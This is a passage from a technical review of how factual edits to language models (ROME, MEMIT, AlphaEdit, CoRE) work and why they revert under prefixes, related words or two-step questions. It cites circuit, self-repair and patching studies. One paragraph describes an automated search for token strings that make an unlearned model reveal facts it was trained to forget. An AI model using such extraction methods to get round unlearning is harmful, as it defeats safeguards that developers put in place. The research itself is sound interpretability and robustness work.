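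Fine-tuning layer 0 had a more abrupt effect. The MLP layer gave "Intel" a logit above 10, and "Intel" was the top word from that point on. When Yao and colleagues edited layers 6, 12 and 18, fine-tuning again moved the new answer up at the edited layer, while with ROME the new answer peaked a few layers later. Both methods also made the model answer "Intel" when asked who created Windows Server.

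Based on these results, Yao and colleagues suggest that edits may leave the stored knowledge as it is and only add a signal to the circuit. This fits the ROME formula, in which the new matrix is the old one plus a correction. But the Intel case is weak evidence for this idea. Intel did create the Platform Controller Hub, and the unedited model did not know this, so the edit added a missing fact. The plots track the rank of the new answer, so they cannot show what happened to an original one.

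*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), a paper on a tool for inspecting edits, describes an edit to a fact that the model could already recall. When the unedited model is given the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", a word related to South Africa first enters the top ten words at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 that replaces the country with Germany, "Germany" is the top word as early as layer 24. The edited fact therefore takes a different path through the model than the original fact did. The edit does not change the weights of the layers that brought out "South Africa", but a single example does not show what those layers contribute afterward.

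A larger study gives some support to the idea that later heads carry the edit. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, applied ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing, which puts the new fact in the prompt, to GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B. They used a fixed set of 120 CounterFact edits. For each layer's attention and MLP output, they calculated how much its contribution to the log probability of an answer changed:

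`ΔC(y) = C_edited(y) − C_unedited(y)`

Here y is either the original or the new answer. The averages cover only cases where the unedited model was right and the edit succeeded. Attention in the middle and late layers provided most of the gain for the new answer. Attention and MLP layers together lowered the original answer in the middle layers. MLP layers contributed very little to the new answer in GPT-2 XL and a modest amount in LLaMA2-7B.

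As with L15H3, the shift in attention under ROME and MEMIT must come from changed inputs. Attention's lower contribution to the original answer also counts against the idea that attention as a whole keeps recalling it regardless of the edit. But a layer's average can hide one head that still writes the original answer, and Cao and colleagues selected edits that had worked. Their method also divides up the final log probability without removing any components, so it cannot show which ones the answer depends on.

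In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) use masks that undo edits and conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old knowledge without overwriting it. Yao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion.

### Self-repair

Circuit discovery assumes that removing an important connection hurts the answer. Self-repair often breaks this assumption.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured each layer's importance in two ways, using a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family and 1,209 CounterFact prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer's output is swapped for its output on a different prompt. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect in most layers and prompts, although it ought to be at least as large because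 the swap also disrupts later layers that use the output.

Ablating one attention layer often caused a later attention layer to contribute more. For example, layer 20 compensated for the loss of layer 18. Some late MLP layers, which normally reduce the top answer's logit, also reduced it less. In the model's middle layers, these effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, cannot be the cause because the model was trained without it.

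If the rest of the network makes up for 70% of an ablated layer's effect, a layer that directly adds 2.0 to the answer's logit would seem to add only 0.6. McGrath and colleagues, who had set out to run automated ablations much like those used to find knowledge circuits, warn that ranking components by total effect does not fully reflect the structure of the intact network, although the ranking is still somewhat informative because the compensation is usually incomplete.

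Redundancy causes a further problem when each removed component stays removed during later tests. In an example with invented numbers, heads A and B can both supply "Paris", and B increases its output when A is missing. The method tests A first and removes it, because the log probability falls by only 0.005, which is below the threshold of 0.01. When the method then tests B, A is no longer there to compensate, so the log probability falls by 0.9 and B stays. The resulting circuit contains only one of the model's two recall paths. If the method had tested B first, it would have removed B and kept A. A circuit can therefore be sufficient for a fact and still leave out the path that brings the original answer back after an edit.

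Single heads show the same behaviour across several model families. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the amount of self-repair as

`self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE`

where Δlogit is the change in the right answer's logit after ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is ablated and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found that it varies greatly from one token to the next, and that it sometimes exceeds the original effect, so that the model does better without the head.

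Self-repair makes spare recall paths plausible, but it does not show that they cause reversions. Ablation removes a signal, whereas an edit adds a competing one. A head that responds to the absence of "Paris" might also respond when an edit replaces it with "Lyon", or it might not, because a strong answer is already present. Neither study edited a model, so this remains open.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's output in five of seven open model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2. The similarity between their outputs averaged about −0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, where negative values mean opposite directions. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show the pattern. In an affected model, the next layer might undo part of what an edited layer writes, an effect that could not be found by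 studying the GPT-2 circuits.

### The choice of zero

Rushing and Nanda show one way that zero ablation, which replaces a removed contribution with zero as Yao and colleagues do, distorts results. Before reading out the answer, most models divide the final state by a factor that grows with the state's size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the model divides by less and all the remaining logits grow. For one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, this happened on every token examined with zero ablation, compared with about 91% when they substituted the head's output from other text. For another head in that model, zero ablation could raise the right answer's logit although the head had been helping it. Yao and colleagues' method would then give the edge a negative score and discard it.

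Other replacement values have problems too. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tests a circuit of 67 heads by keeping those heads and the late MLP layers and replacing the output of all other heads at the position where the model answers. When the replacements were averages over natural text, the circuit failed completely, and the answer's lead of 1.13 in log probability became a deficit of about 0.8 to 0.9. That circuit handles a different task, but the result shows that the replacement value can determine whether a circuit seems to work.

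### What the rest of the model still holds

Researchers test whether a circuit is sufficient by running it alone, and whether it is necessary by running its complement, which is everything outside the circuit. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes both tests as standard practice and reports that the complements of its circuits score close to random circuits. Yao and colleagues report only the sufficiency test. If the complement of the France circuit could still produce "French", the model would have a second recall path, which an edit to the circuit alone could miss.

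Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing*, trained a mask over individual weights in GPT-2 to find the 5% or 50% that best reproduced a classification task. They then tested each circuit and its complement (the remaining weights) on 198 facts such as "A British Shorthair is a kind of cat". The circuits gave the true answers higher probabilities than their complements did, but the complements still held some of the facts.

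They also fine-tuned each part to give a false answer and found that the circuits were harder to change than the complements. The full model was easier to edit than either part. One would expect this if knowledge is concentrated in some weights and partly duplicated in others. However, a circuit derived from a grammar task behaved much like one derived from the facts themselves, so it is doubtful that these masks isolate where particular facts are stored.

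The same doubt applies to circuits of heads and layers in larger models. *GKnow* (2026) uses a faster method to build circuits for questions about gender in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Circuits with less than 1% of the edges can be enough there, which suggests that larger models can have sparse circuits too. But one task's circuit reproduced the model's behaviour on a second task better than the second task's own circuit did. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) tests its circuits on other tasks, with several replacement values, and against random circuits. Of these checks, the knowledge-circuit paper includes the comparison with random circuits.

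Later work has mostly used knowledge circuits as a tool. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) applies them to a type of hallucination, and *CaKE* (2025) and *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) use them to design new editing methods. None of the three repeats the original comparison of circuits before and after a ROME edit.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

If a method could locate a fact in certain layers, editing those layers should work best. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They used causal tracing to measure how much each MLP layer contributed to each fact, then applied ROME at nine different layers. Their main score is the share of the possible gain that the edit achieves for the new answer:

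`rewrite score = (p_after(o*) − p_before(o*)) / (1 − p_before(o*))`

The average score was 99% at layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the score, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, edits worked slightly less well for facts that tracing located there, with a correlation of −0.13 between the tracing result and the score.

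Hase and colleagues then tried editing tasks that resemble tracing more closely, such as erasing a fact or making the model answer correctly when the subject's input is noisy. They also tried MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. Tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation in edit success.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, an edit in one layer can override information from others. The model may then revert to the original answer because a successful edit need not change the layers where that answer was stored. In GPT-J, tracing located many facts outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for instance in layers 16 to 20. Their contribution could remain after the edit, outweighed on the edit prompt but still available.

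Hase and colleagues did not directly test whether edits at a fact's traced location revert less often than edits elsewhere. They scored edits on the edit prompt, on paraphrases and on similar subjects, but not on prompts meant to bring the original answer back, so this remains possible. They also caution that their results cover only short English prompts and may not apply to models larger than GPT-J.

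Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar gap for attention heads, though they studied truthfulness rather than factual recall. In Alpaca-7B, they compared the 16 heads whose states best separated true from false answers with 16 heads chosen at random. A standard intervention made the model's answers much more truthful when applied to the selected heads than to the random ones. When they optimized the intervention for each set, the random heads often did just as well. Of 24 random heads tested one at a time, five were also about as effective as fine-tuning the whole model. An edit that changes the output is therefore weak evidence of where the model stored the information before the edit.

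### A comparison that edited models still need

Yao and colleagues compared circuits in unedited models, but their design could also test whether another recall path takes over after an edit. They built one circuit for a question alone and another for the same question preceded by a worked example. The second circuit included new heads, most of which attended to the example. Ablating the new heads cut performance on comparative adjectives from 62.24 to 32.55, while ablating random heads cut it only to 58.18. On people's occupations, performance fell from 35.17 to 23.27, compared with 31.60 for random heads.

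An equivalent test for a reversion would build two circuits in the edited model, one for a prompt on which the edit holds and one for a prompt on which the original answer returns. If ablating the heads that appear only in the second circuit restored the new answer, that would be evidence of a path that the edit missed. The test would also have to rule out copying from text added to the prompt.

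## Prompts that bring the original answer back

To compare prompts on which an edit holds with prompts on which it fails, Xie and colleagues caused failures by putting text about the original answer before the edit prompt. They then examined what had changed inside the edited models. Their experiments are the most direct evidence that attention heads take part in reversion, but every prefix names the original answer, so the model could be copying it from there.

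### Three kinds of prefix

Each prefix starts from the original answer o:

- The summary prefix is a passage about o from Wikipedia, at most three sentences long.
- The repetition prefix is the name of o several times in a row.
- The question prefix is a yes-or-no question that contains the subject, the relation and o, such as the question about Joe Biden. Another language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, wrote these questions.

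Xie and colleagues measure reversion with two scores. OM is the share of prefixed prompts for which the model predicts the original answer o. OP is the share for which o is more probable than the edited answer o*, even if another word is more probable than both.

The prompts come from CounterFact and ZsRE, a question-answering dataset common in editing papers. The models are LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table shows OM on the CounterFact prompts for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a later method that restricts the weight change to directions that barely affect other facts.

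| Model | Method | Summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | ROME | 54.95% | 61.74% | 38.37% |
| LLaMA3-8B | MEMIT | 52.75% | 40.15% | 37.21% |
| LLaMA3-8B | AlphaEdit | 72.53% | 68.18% | 34.52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 55.95% | 52.60% | 64.20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 34.52% | 30.73% | 37.04% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | 53.57% | 47.92% | 40.74% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ROME | 59.52% | 48.72% | 68.48% |
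| Qwen2.5-14B | MEMIT | 74.21% | 79.49% | 66.30% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AlphaEdit | 72.62% | 67.95% | 55.43% |

Efficacy was above 98% in all of these settings, so the standard score does not detect the problem. PMET, which optimizes attention states but updates only MLP weights, scored 70.33%, 66.67% and 39.29% with the three prefixes on LLaMA3-8B. r-ROME, the corrected version of ROME, did no better than the original.

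No prefix or method is consistently the worst. The question prefix did the least damage in LLaMA3-8B but the most for ROME in both Qwen models. MEMIT's rates roughly doubled between the two Qwen models. Some of the samples are also small. The summary results for LLaMA3-8B are consistent with a set of 91 prompts, in which case ROME's lead over MEMIT there would be two prompts. The ZsRE results for Qwen2.5-14B are consistent with sets of only 15 to 22 prompts.

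Those ZsRE results also show why OM and OP can differ. With the summary prefix, MEMIT had an OP of 95.45% and an OM of 31.82%. The original answer almost always outranked the new one, but in most cases the model predicted neither, so the edit failed without a full reversion.

### Why these are not base rates

Xie and colleagues started with facts that the unedited model answered correctly, edited each one with ROME, and added the prefixes to the prompts. They kept only the prompts for which the edited model gave the original answer. They repeated this with MEMIT and with MEND, a method that trains a separate network to produce weight changes. The combined set has 1,011 CounterFact prompts and 469 ZsRE prompts.

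ROME's 54.95% therefore means that ROME failed on about half of a set of prompts that had each made at least one of three methods fail. It does not mean that half of all ROME edits would fail after a Wikipedia summary. The paper does not state how many prompts Xie and colleagues tried, so readers cannot calculate the failure rate on unselected prompts.

Some prompts were selected because ROME and MEMIT failed on them, which should make those two look worse than methods that were not used in the selection. AlphaEdit was not used, yet it had higher rates than both on LLaMA3-8B with the summary and repetition prefixes, so selection does not explain that difference.

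### Patching the edited model

To find out where the prefix acts, Xie and colleagues took models edited with ROME and with MEMIT and patched hidden states from each model's run with the prefix into its run without the prefix, one position and layer at a time.

Patching at the last subject token had an effect in the early layers, where it lowered the probability of the new answer but left it above that of the original answer. At the last position, the patch had an effect in the late layers and made the original answer more likely than the new one. Xie and colleagues call this late change the reversal of the residual stream.

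The design guarantees some of that late reversal. Patching the final layer replaces the state that the model decodes into its answer, so the patched run has to give the same answer as the prefixed run. The informative result is how many layers below the final one also produce the reversal when patched.

They next asked whether the prefix builds up the original answer at the last subject token or only holds back the new one. For each layer they computed an inhibition score from the logit lens:

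`IS(l) = −log P_lens(o* | h(l))`

where h(l) is the state at the last subject token after layer l. A higher score means a weaker new answer. In LLaMA3-8B the score was higher with the prefix than without it in layers such as 5 to 15. The original answer also ranked below the new one at that token throughout the earlier layers. The prefix therefore weakens the edit at the subject, but the original answer does not visibly return there.

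This is a fall in β·E in the formula `β·E − U`, and it is consistent with both a mismatched key and an overfitted value. Both interpretations depend on the logit lens, which may not decode the state reliably in these layers.

### Late attention

Xie and colleagues applied the logit lens to the input and output of each component at the last position. In every layer, the MLP's output gave the original answer a lower probability than its input did. In some late attention layers, the output favoured the original answer much more strongly than the input did.

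They then set the output of these late attention layers to zero (for example, layer 27 in LLaMA3-8B after a ROME edit) while the model processed the prefixed prompt. When they patched states from this altered run into the plain run, the original answer no longer overtook the new one.

This is evidence that the late reversal depends on those attention layers. However, the patched run mixes two conditions, because all positions except the last keep their states from the plain prompt, and the later layers of the plain run still work normally. The test does not show that the model would give the new answer to the prefixed prompt if those layers were missing. Ablating individual heads comes closer to testing this.

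For each head, Xie and colleagues decoded what the head writes at the last position and read off the probability of the original answer. They zeroed every head for which this probability exceeded 0.1 and ran the prefixed prompts again. The figures are average probabilities, in percent:

| Model | Method | Original answer, intact | Original answer, ablated | New answer, intact | New answer, ablated |
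|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | ROME | 57.17 | 35.58 | 16.49 | 20.71 |
| LLaMA3-8B | MEMIT | 56.90 | 37.36 | 15.68 | 18.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 57.83 | 36.52 | 11.84 | 17.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 57.54 | 32.40 | 12.21 | 26.08 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ROME | 55.71 | 39.99 | 13.99 | 21.40 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MEMIT | 55.03 | 37.25 | 13.79 | 22.24 |

The heads clearly matter, but removing them still leaves the original answer ahead of the new one in all six settings. The smallest lead is about 6 points, in Qwen2.5-7B with MEMIT. Removing the heads weakened the original answer more than it restored the edit. In LLaMA3-8B with ROME, the original answer lost 21.59 points and the new answer gained only 4.22, so more than 17 points went to other words.

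Several things could account for the rest. Heads below the threshold may each add a little, MLP layers at the last position may promote the original answer, or the edit's signal may be too weak to produce the new answer even without interference. Self-repair may also make the ablation understate the heads' effect. The results are averages, so some prompts may have switched to the new answer while others barely changed. Xie and colleagues don't report a comparison with randomly chosen heads, which would show how much of the drop comes from removing heads in general.

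### Singular vectors of the heads

Xie and colleagues also looked for the part of each head that carries the original answer. A head's last step multiplies a vector x by an output matrix. Singular value decomposition splits that matrix into a sum of simple pieces, so that the head's output becomes

`z = Σ λ_i u_i,  with λ_i = σ_i · (v_iᵀ x)`

The left singular vectors u_i are fixed directions that the head can write. The coefficient λ_i depends on the prompt and determines how much of u_i the head writes.

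They set each coefficient to zero in turn and measured how much the decoded probability of the original answer fell. They then decoded only the 5% or 10% of vectors with the largest effect. For head L27H20 in LLaMA3-8B after ROME edits, the top 5% of vectors put the original answer among the five most probable words in 64.39% of cases, and the new answer in 4.55%. Results varied a lot between heads. For L23H27, the original answer was among the top five in only 6.06% of cases.

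The method picks vectors for their effect on the original answer, so we would expect them to favour it. The gap between the two answers is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

Ablation is a better test of whether the vectors matter. Removing the top 10% in LLaMA3-8B after ROME edits lowered the figure for the original answer from 61.41% to 48.64% and raised the figure for the new one from 16.12% to 22.65%. Across the six settings, the figure for the original answer fell by 8 to 13 percentage points but again stayed well above that for the new one.

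We also can't tell from the u_i where the answer came from. They are part of the weights, but they only describe what the head can write. If the head reads "Paris" from the prefix, x contains information about "Paris", and the coefficients make the head write it. The same vectors may be active if the head reads "Paris" from the state at "France", so finding them does not show that the head stores the fact.

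Xie and colleagues repeated the analysis on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget information without replacing it. They trained LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct to forget facts about 50 targets, then searched automatically for strings of tokens that made the model reveal the information when added after the question. The search produced 50 working cases across 26 targets. Some attention heads in late layers still wrote the answer, and removing the top 10% of their vectors cut its probability from 53.95% to 28.97%.

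The copying objection applies less to these cases than to the prefixes, since the search does not require the string to contain the answer. The search may still have found a string that does, and the paper doesn't report a check. This unlearning method also changes the weights differently from an MLP edit, so the result is little evidence about which recall paths ROME or MEMIT leave intact.

### Copying explains the same results

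The repetition and question prefixes contain the original answer by construction, and an encyclopedia summary nearly always names its subject. Xie and colleagues then chose heads because they write this same word at the last position. A head that copies words from earlier in the prompt would pass their test, and removing it would lower the original answer, even if no unedited component had any memory of the fact. With C for what the model copies from the text, the formula for an edited model becomes:

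`score(o*) − score(o) ≈ β·E − U − C`

A prefix could lower β, raise U and add C at the same time. Patching at the subject gives evidence about β·E. The head ablation measures some mixture of U and C, and only U concerns recall from weights.

Unedited models copy words from their prompts so readily that a prompt containing the original answer could plausibly bring it back after an edit. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put short contexts in front of questions about other facts and measured how this changed the scores and probabilities of the context's words as answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the single word "Asia" is enough to disturb the answer to which continent Greece is on. Even a random word gets a higher score after appearing once. The words they tracked usually start with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, which can rise 10- to 100-fold. The effect, which they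 call contextual entrainment, appeared in all five models they tried, including GPT-2 XL and an instruction-tuned model.

On questions about capitals, naming another capital in the prompt raised that word's logit from 8.75 to 12.99 on average. The right capital's logit rose only slightly, so its lead fell from 10.76 to 7.69, but it still ranked first. An edited model may start from a much smaller lead. If the new answer leads the original by 2 on the plain prompt, a mention of the original with an equally strong effect would reverse the order with no help from any recall path. The comparison is rough because the figures come from an unedited model and from words that were wrong answers to the question.

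Niu and colleagues then trained a mask to find the heads responsible. For capitals, they identified 36 of the model's 1,024 heads. Setting these to zero moved the named word's average rank from 37.5 back to 1,289.6, not far from its rank of 1,756.7 without any context. The model still answered questions on other relations about as well as before, so copying and recall are at least partly separable. If zeroing the copying heads in an edited model restored the new answer, copying could explain the reversion without a second memory of the fact.

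Copying alone doesn't easily explain why MEMIT's reversion rates on CounterFact rose sharply from the 7-billion to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model in Xie and colleagues' data. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that entrainment also affects whole sentences but weakens as models grow. The rise could instead come from weaker edits in the larger model, so it is only limited evidence that copying is not the whole cause.

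### Separating in-context answers from memorized ones

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, separated the two sources by making them disagree. They gave models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. If the model answers London, it used the text, and if it answers Warsaw, it used its training. They used all combinations of 248 capitals, for a total of 62,992 prompts.

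They measured how much each head favoured one city over the other. In Pythia-1.4b, head 7 in layer 15 mattered most for memorized answers. Multiplying part of this head's computation by −0.7 raised the share of answers from the text from 26% to 86.2% and cut memorized answers from 43% to 4%. Pushing the model toward memorized answers was much harder, and the best setting raised them only to about 50%.

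Xie and colleagues could not separate the sources this way because the word in their prompts is the same as the memorized answer. A head that writes "Paris" gets the same score whether it copied the word from the prefix or retrieved the memorized answer at "France".

Yu and colleagues also decoded the singular vectors of the memory head and found many geographical words, which were less prominent in a head that favoured answers from the text. Decoding could therefore help distinguish recall from copying, since a head that recalls facts might have vectors for one subject area, whereas a copying head should be able to write almost any word. L27H20 wrote the original answer in nearly two thirds of cases, even though CounterFact covers many kinds of relation. That breadth suggests copying, but some extraction heads also serve several relations, and Yu and colleagues found another memory head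 whose vectors had no clear theme.

In a test directly relevant to the prefixes, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024, *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*) gave GPT-2 XL a question preceded by two sentences, one with the true capital and one with a false one. The model gave the true capital 97.6% of the time. They then blocked attention from the last position to different parts of the text and found that when a sentence named the memorized answer, the model copied it from that sentence instead of extracting it from the subject.

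The experiment used an unedited model, and its helpful sentence stated the fact outright, which a list of repeated names does not do. Still, it shows that a model can switch to copying an answer from its prompt even when it could recall that answer, and an edited model whose prefix contains the original answer is in a similar position.

Jin and colleagues also used a kind of patching that would work as a control. They ran the model on a text that names a false answer, then on the same text with that name replaced by a placeholder for an unknown word. They then gave one head its output from the placeholder run, held all other heads fixed, and measured the change in the model's preference. If the preference changes, the head's effect depends on the name in the text.

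Removing the attention heads that worked against memorized answers raised the average share of those answers on questions about capitals from 49.7% to 93.7% across eight models. Removing the heads that worked against using the text in the prompt raised use of that text from 50.3% to 88.8%.

The labels on these heads are not stable enough to reuse in an edited model. Scaling Yu and colleagues' memory head in the same way did not shift answers as expected on CounterFact. Niu and colleagues found a different set of 30 to 110 copying heads for each relation, although Jin and colleagues report that the heads they found carry over between relations. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that, on a newer benchmark, heads can switch roles after a slight change in how strongly the text and the memory conflict.

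A control for the prefix tests would therefore have to measure heads in the edited model, on the same prompts. For an edit that changes the capital of France from Paris to Lyon, it could take any of these forms:

| Change to the test | Result if the model copies | Result if it recalls from weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix names Marseille, not Paris | Marseille gains | Paris returns |
| Placeholder replaces "Paris" in the prefix | Lyon holds | Paris returns |
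| Prefix names Paris, question is about Italy | Paris gains there too | Paris gains little |
| No later token can attend to "Paris" in the prefix | Lyon returns | Paris still returns |

The last change has to block every later token from attending to "Paris", since information about it could otherwise reach the last position through the words in between. Results are likely to be mixed, because a mention of Paris might both supply the word and make some heads attend more strongly to "France", in which case each control would remove only part of the effect. The placeholder leaves the rest of the summary in place, so a model could guess Paris from a description of the Seine or the Eiffel Tower.

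### Contexts that leave the answer out

*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CHED, a benchmark that takes 21,782 facts from CounterFact and puts a sentence of at most 20 words in front of each edit prompt. Some of these sentences contain the subject, the original answer or the new answer. Others contain a "hop word", an entity that the Wikidata database links directly to one of those three.

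For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, the hop word (a word linked to the original answer) is "FIBA", and its context is the sentence "FIBA regulates international competitions, ensuring fair play among teams worldwide." Park and colleagues chose hop words that were rare in their collection and close in meaning to the entity, because these disturbed edits most. GPT-4o mini wrote the sentences, and a check removed any that contained the subject, the original answer or the new answer. They made an exception when the hop word itself contained one of these, as "WikiProject Football" contains "football", so most, but not all, of the contexts omit the original answer.

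An edit succeeds in this benchmark only if the next 50 tokens contain the new answer but not the original. The table shows success rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 1,000 edits. CoRE is the method Park and colleagues propose.

| Text before the edit prompt | Unedited model | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Names the subject | 1.1% | 86.4% | 89.0% |
| Names the original answer | 0.4% | 46.4% | 55.4% |
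| Names the new answer | 40.1% | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Word linked to the subject | 0.9% | 82.2% | 89.0% |
| Word linked to the original answer | 0.9% | 72.7% | 83.1% |
| Word linked to the new answer | 13.0% | 88.0% | 93.2% |

On Llama, MEMIT failed on 9.1% of prompts with no added text, 27.3% of prompts that began with a word linked to the original answer, and 53.6% of prompts that began with a sentence naming it. Its failure rates on Mistral-7B-Instruct were similar, at 13.5%, 29.0% and 49.5%. PMET failed on 64.0% of the Llama prompts whose prefix named the original answer.

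Prompts that named the original answer hurt edits far more than prompts that contained only a related word. But related words alone lowered MEMIT's success rate by 18 points, so copying the answer from the prompt can't explain every failure.

Not all of these failures are reversions. An edited model would also fail if it answered with some third word, or if it gave the new answer and mentioned the original later, as in one output that said people in Colombia understand English and then added that the official language is Spanish. When Park and colleagues checked only the first 10 tokens of output, MEMIT succeeded on 86.5% of prompts with a word linked to the original answer, compared with 72.7% in the 50-token test. If the edits were the same in both tests, about half of the failures in the 50-token test appeared only after the first 10 tokens.

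Park and colleagues include the unedited model mainly as a baseline, but its results also help with the question of copying. The unedited Llama model produced the new answer on 1.3% of prompts without added text and on 40.1% when a sentence named that answer. The model had never learned the false fact, so nearly all of the 39-point rise must come from the text. Naming the original answer lowered MEMIT's score by a similar amount, 44.5 points. The two changes are not strictly comparable, but one sentence that names an answer can evidently shift a model's output this much even when the model has no stored fact to recall.

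The related words have the same symmetric effect. A word linked to the new answer raised the unedited model's score by 11.7 points although, again, the model had not stored that fact. Words can therefore move a model towards an answer by association.

### What attention to related words shows

Park and colleagues ran controls to see whether any added text would have the same effect. On the 10-token measure, MEMIT scored 86.5% after sentences with words linked to the original answer, 88.2% when random words replaced the linked ones, and 92.4% after random sentences. The linked words had little effect beyond that of adding any text.

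The difference was clearer when the same text appeared in a user's message and the model completed the fact in its reply, with scores of 73.9%, 85.2% and 87.4%. Park and colleagues suspect that dialogue training makes models attend more to what users write. In another test, the linked word alone lowered the success rate about as much as the full sentence did (to 73.2% and 72.7%).

They attribute this to the model attending too much to the linked words. They averaged the attention weights from the last token over all layers and heads, and counted how often the linked word received the highest weight of any word in the added text. This happened far more often than the 21% expected by chance. In one of their examples, the prompt "Tim Cook, who works for" follows a question about who develops the iPhone, and the logit lens shows "Apple" emerging in later layers of the edited model.

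Attention weights show where a head attends but not what it contributes, and an average over all heads cannot identify the ones that matter. Park and colleagues did not ablate any heads. In the iPhone example, the answer may also involve neither copying nor recall of the edited fact. A head may read "Apple" from the state at "iPhone" because the weights also store the fact that Apple makes the iPhone, which the edit was not meant to change. The subject heads that Chughtai and colleagues found work in a similar way.

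A benchmark like CHED can rule out most literal copying without showing whether the model recalls that Apple employs Tim Cook. A cleaner test would pair the same context with a person who has no connection to Apple. If the probability of "Apple" rose as much for that person as for Tim Cook, the context alone would explain the increase.

### Making the edit stronger across contexts

CoRE keeps MEMIT's update to MLP weights and changes how it computes the desired output. MEMIT optimizes this output with short texts that begin with common words such as "The" or "Because". Park and colleagues found that these texts vary the hidden state very little, so they use 15 sentences that contain the subject, the original answer or the new answer. They also add a penalty:

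`L_prefix = λ/(L·D) · Σ_layers Σ_(i<j) ‖h_i − h_j‖²`

Here h_i is the hidden state with context i, L the number of layers, D the size of the state, and λ the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows when the edited fact produces different states in different contexts. After ordinary MEMIT edits, these differences at the last subject token were larger than before the edit, as expected if β varies with the context.

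When the prompt included a word linked to the original answer, CoRE raised the edit success rate from 72.7% to 83.1% in the Llama model and from 71.0% to 79.8% in Mistral. In the Llama model, the new sentences alone raised it to 80.1%, and adding the penalty brought it to 83.1%. Averaged over five tests of general ability, CoRE scored about the same as MEMIT (47.6 against 47.1), while the unedited model scored 49.9.

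These gains bear on both explanations because CoRE leaves every attention weight unchanged. They do not rule out heads that recall the original answer regardless of the edit, since a stronger or steadier β·E can outweigh those heads, but they show that the strength of the edit's own signal decides many of the cases.

The gain was smaller when the text named the original answer. Edit success rose from 46.4% to 55.4%, even though CoRE had optimized on sentences that contained that answer. This is also the condition in which it is hardest to tell whether the model is copying the original answer from the text or recalling it.

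## Two-step questions that look the fact up in unedited layers

A two-step question can test an edited fact without naming its subject or its answer. Suppose an edit changes the official language of France from French to Korean, and the model now completes "The official language of France is" with "Korean". The prompt "The official language of the country where Victor Hugo was born is" depends on the same fact, but the model first has to work out that the country is France. France is called the bridge entity because it is the answer to the first step and the subject of the second.

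If the edited model answers "French", the edit has reverted. If it answers "France" or "Spanish", the edit has failed without bringing back the original answer. Unlike with the prefixes in the previous section, a head cannot copy the original answer from the prompt, because neither "France" nor "French" appears in it.

### How an edit at a named subject gets missed

Suppose that ROME made the edit in layer 5. The changed matrix applies at every token position, so the edit does not depend on the word "France" itself. It takes effect wherever the key in layer 5 resembles k*. The two-step prompt could avoid it like this (the layer numbers are illustrative):

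1. The prompt passes through layer 5 before any position represents France. β is close to 0 everywhere, and the layer gives its old output.
2. Around layer 9, the model resolves the first step, and the state at "born" comes to represent France.
3. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last position, "is".
4. MLP layers around layer 18 combine "France" with "official language" at that position. Their weights are unchanged, so if they hold the fact, they return "French".

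The model passes through its layers once for each token it produces, so the state for France never goes back through layer 5 unless the model writes the name out as text. If β were 0.05, the invented values from the Paris example (E = 3.0 and U = 1.7) would make `β·E − U` equal to −1.55, which leaves the original answer ahead.

Edits to the first fact should work better. If the edit changes Victor Hugo's country of birth, the prompt names the edited subject, so the key at "Hugo" can match as usual.

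### When the model resolves each step

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for these stages in six unedited models from the LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3 and Pythia families. They built 82,020 two-step prompts from Wikidata. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for example, the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono.

Some of these prompts don't need two steps, because a model might associate the song directly with Yoko Ono or guess a famous person. Biran and colleagues therefore dropped every prompt that the model still answered correctly without the song's title or without the words "the performer of". This removed about 10% to 14% of the prompts, depending on the model.

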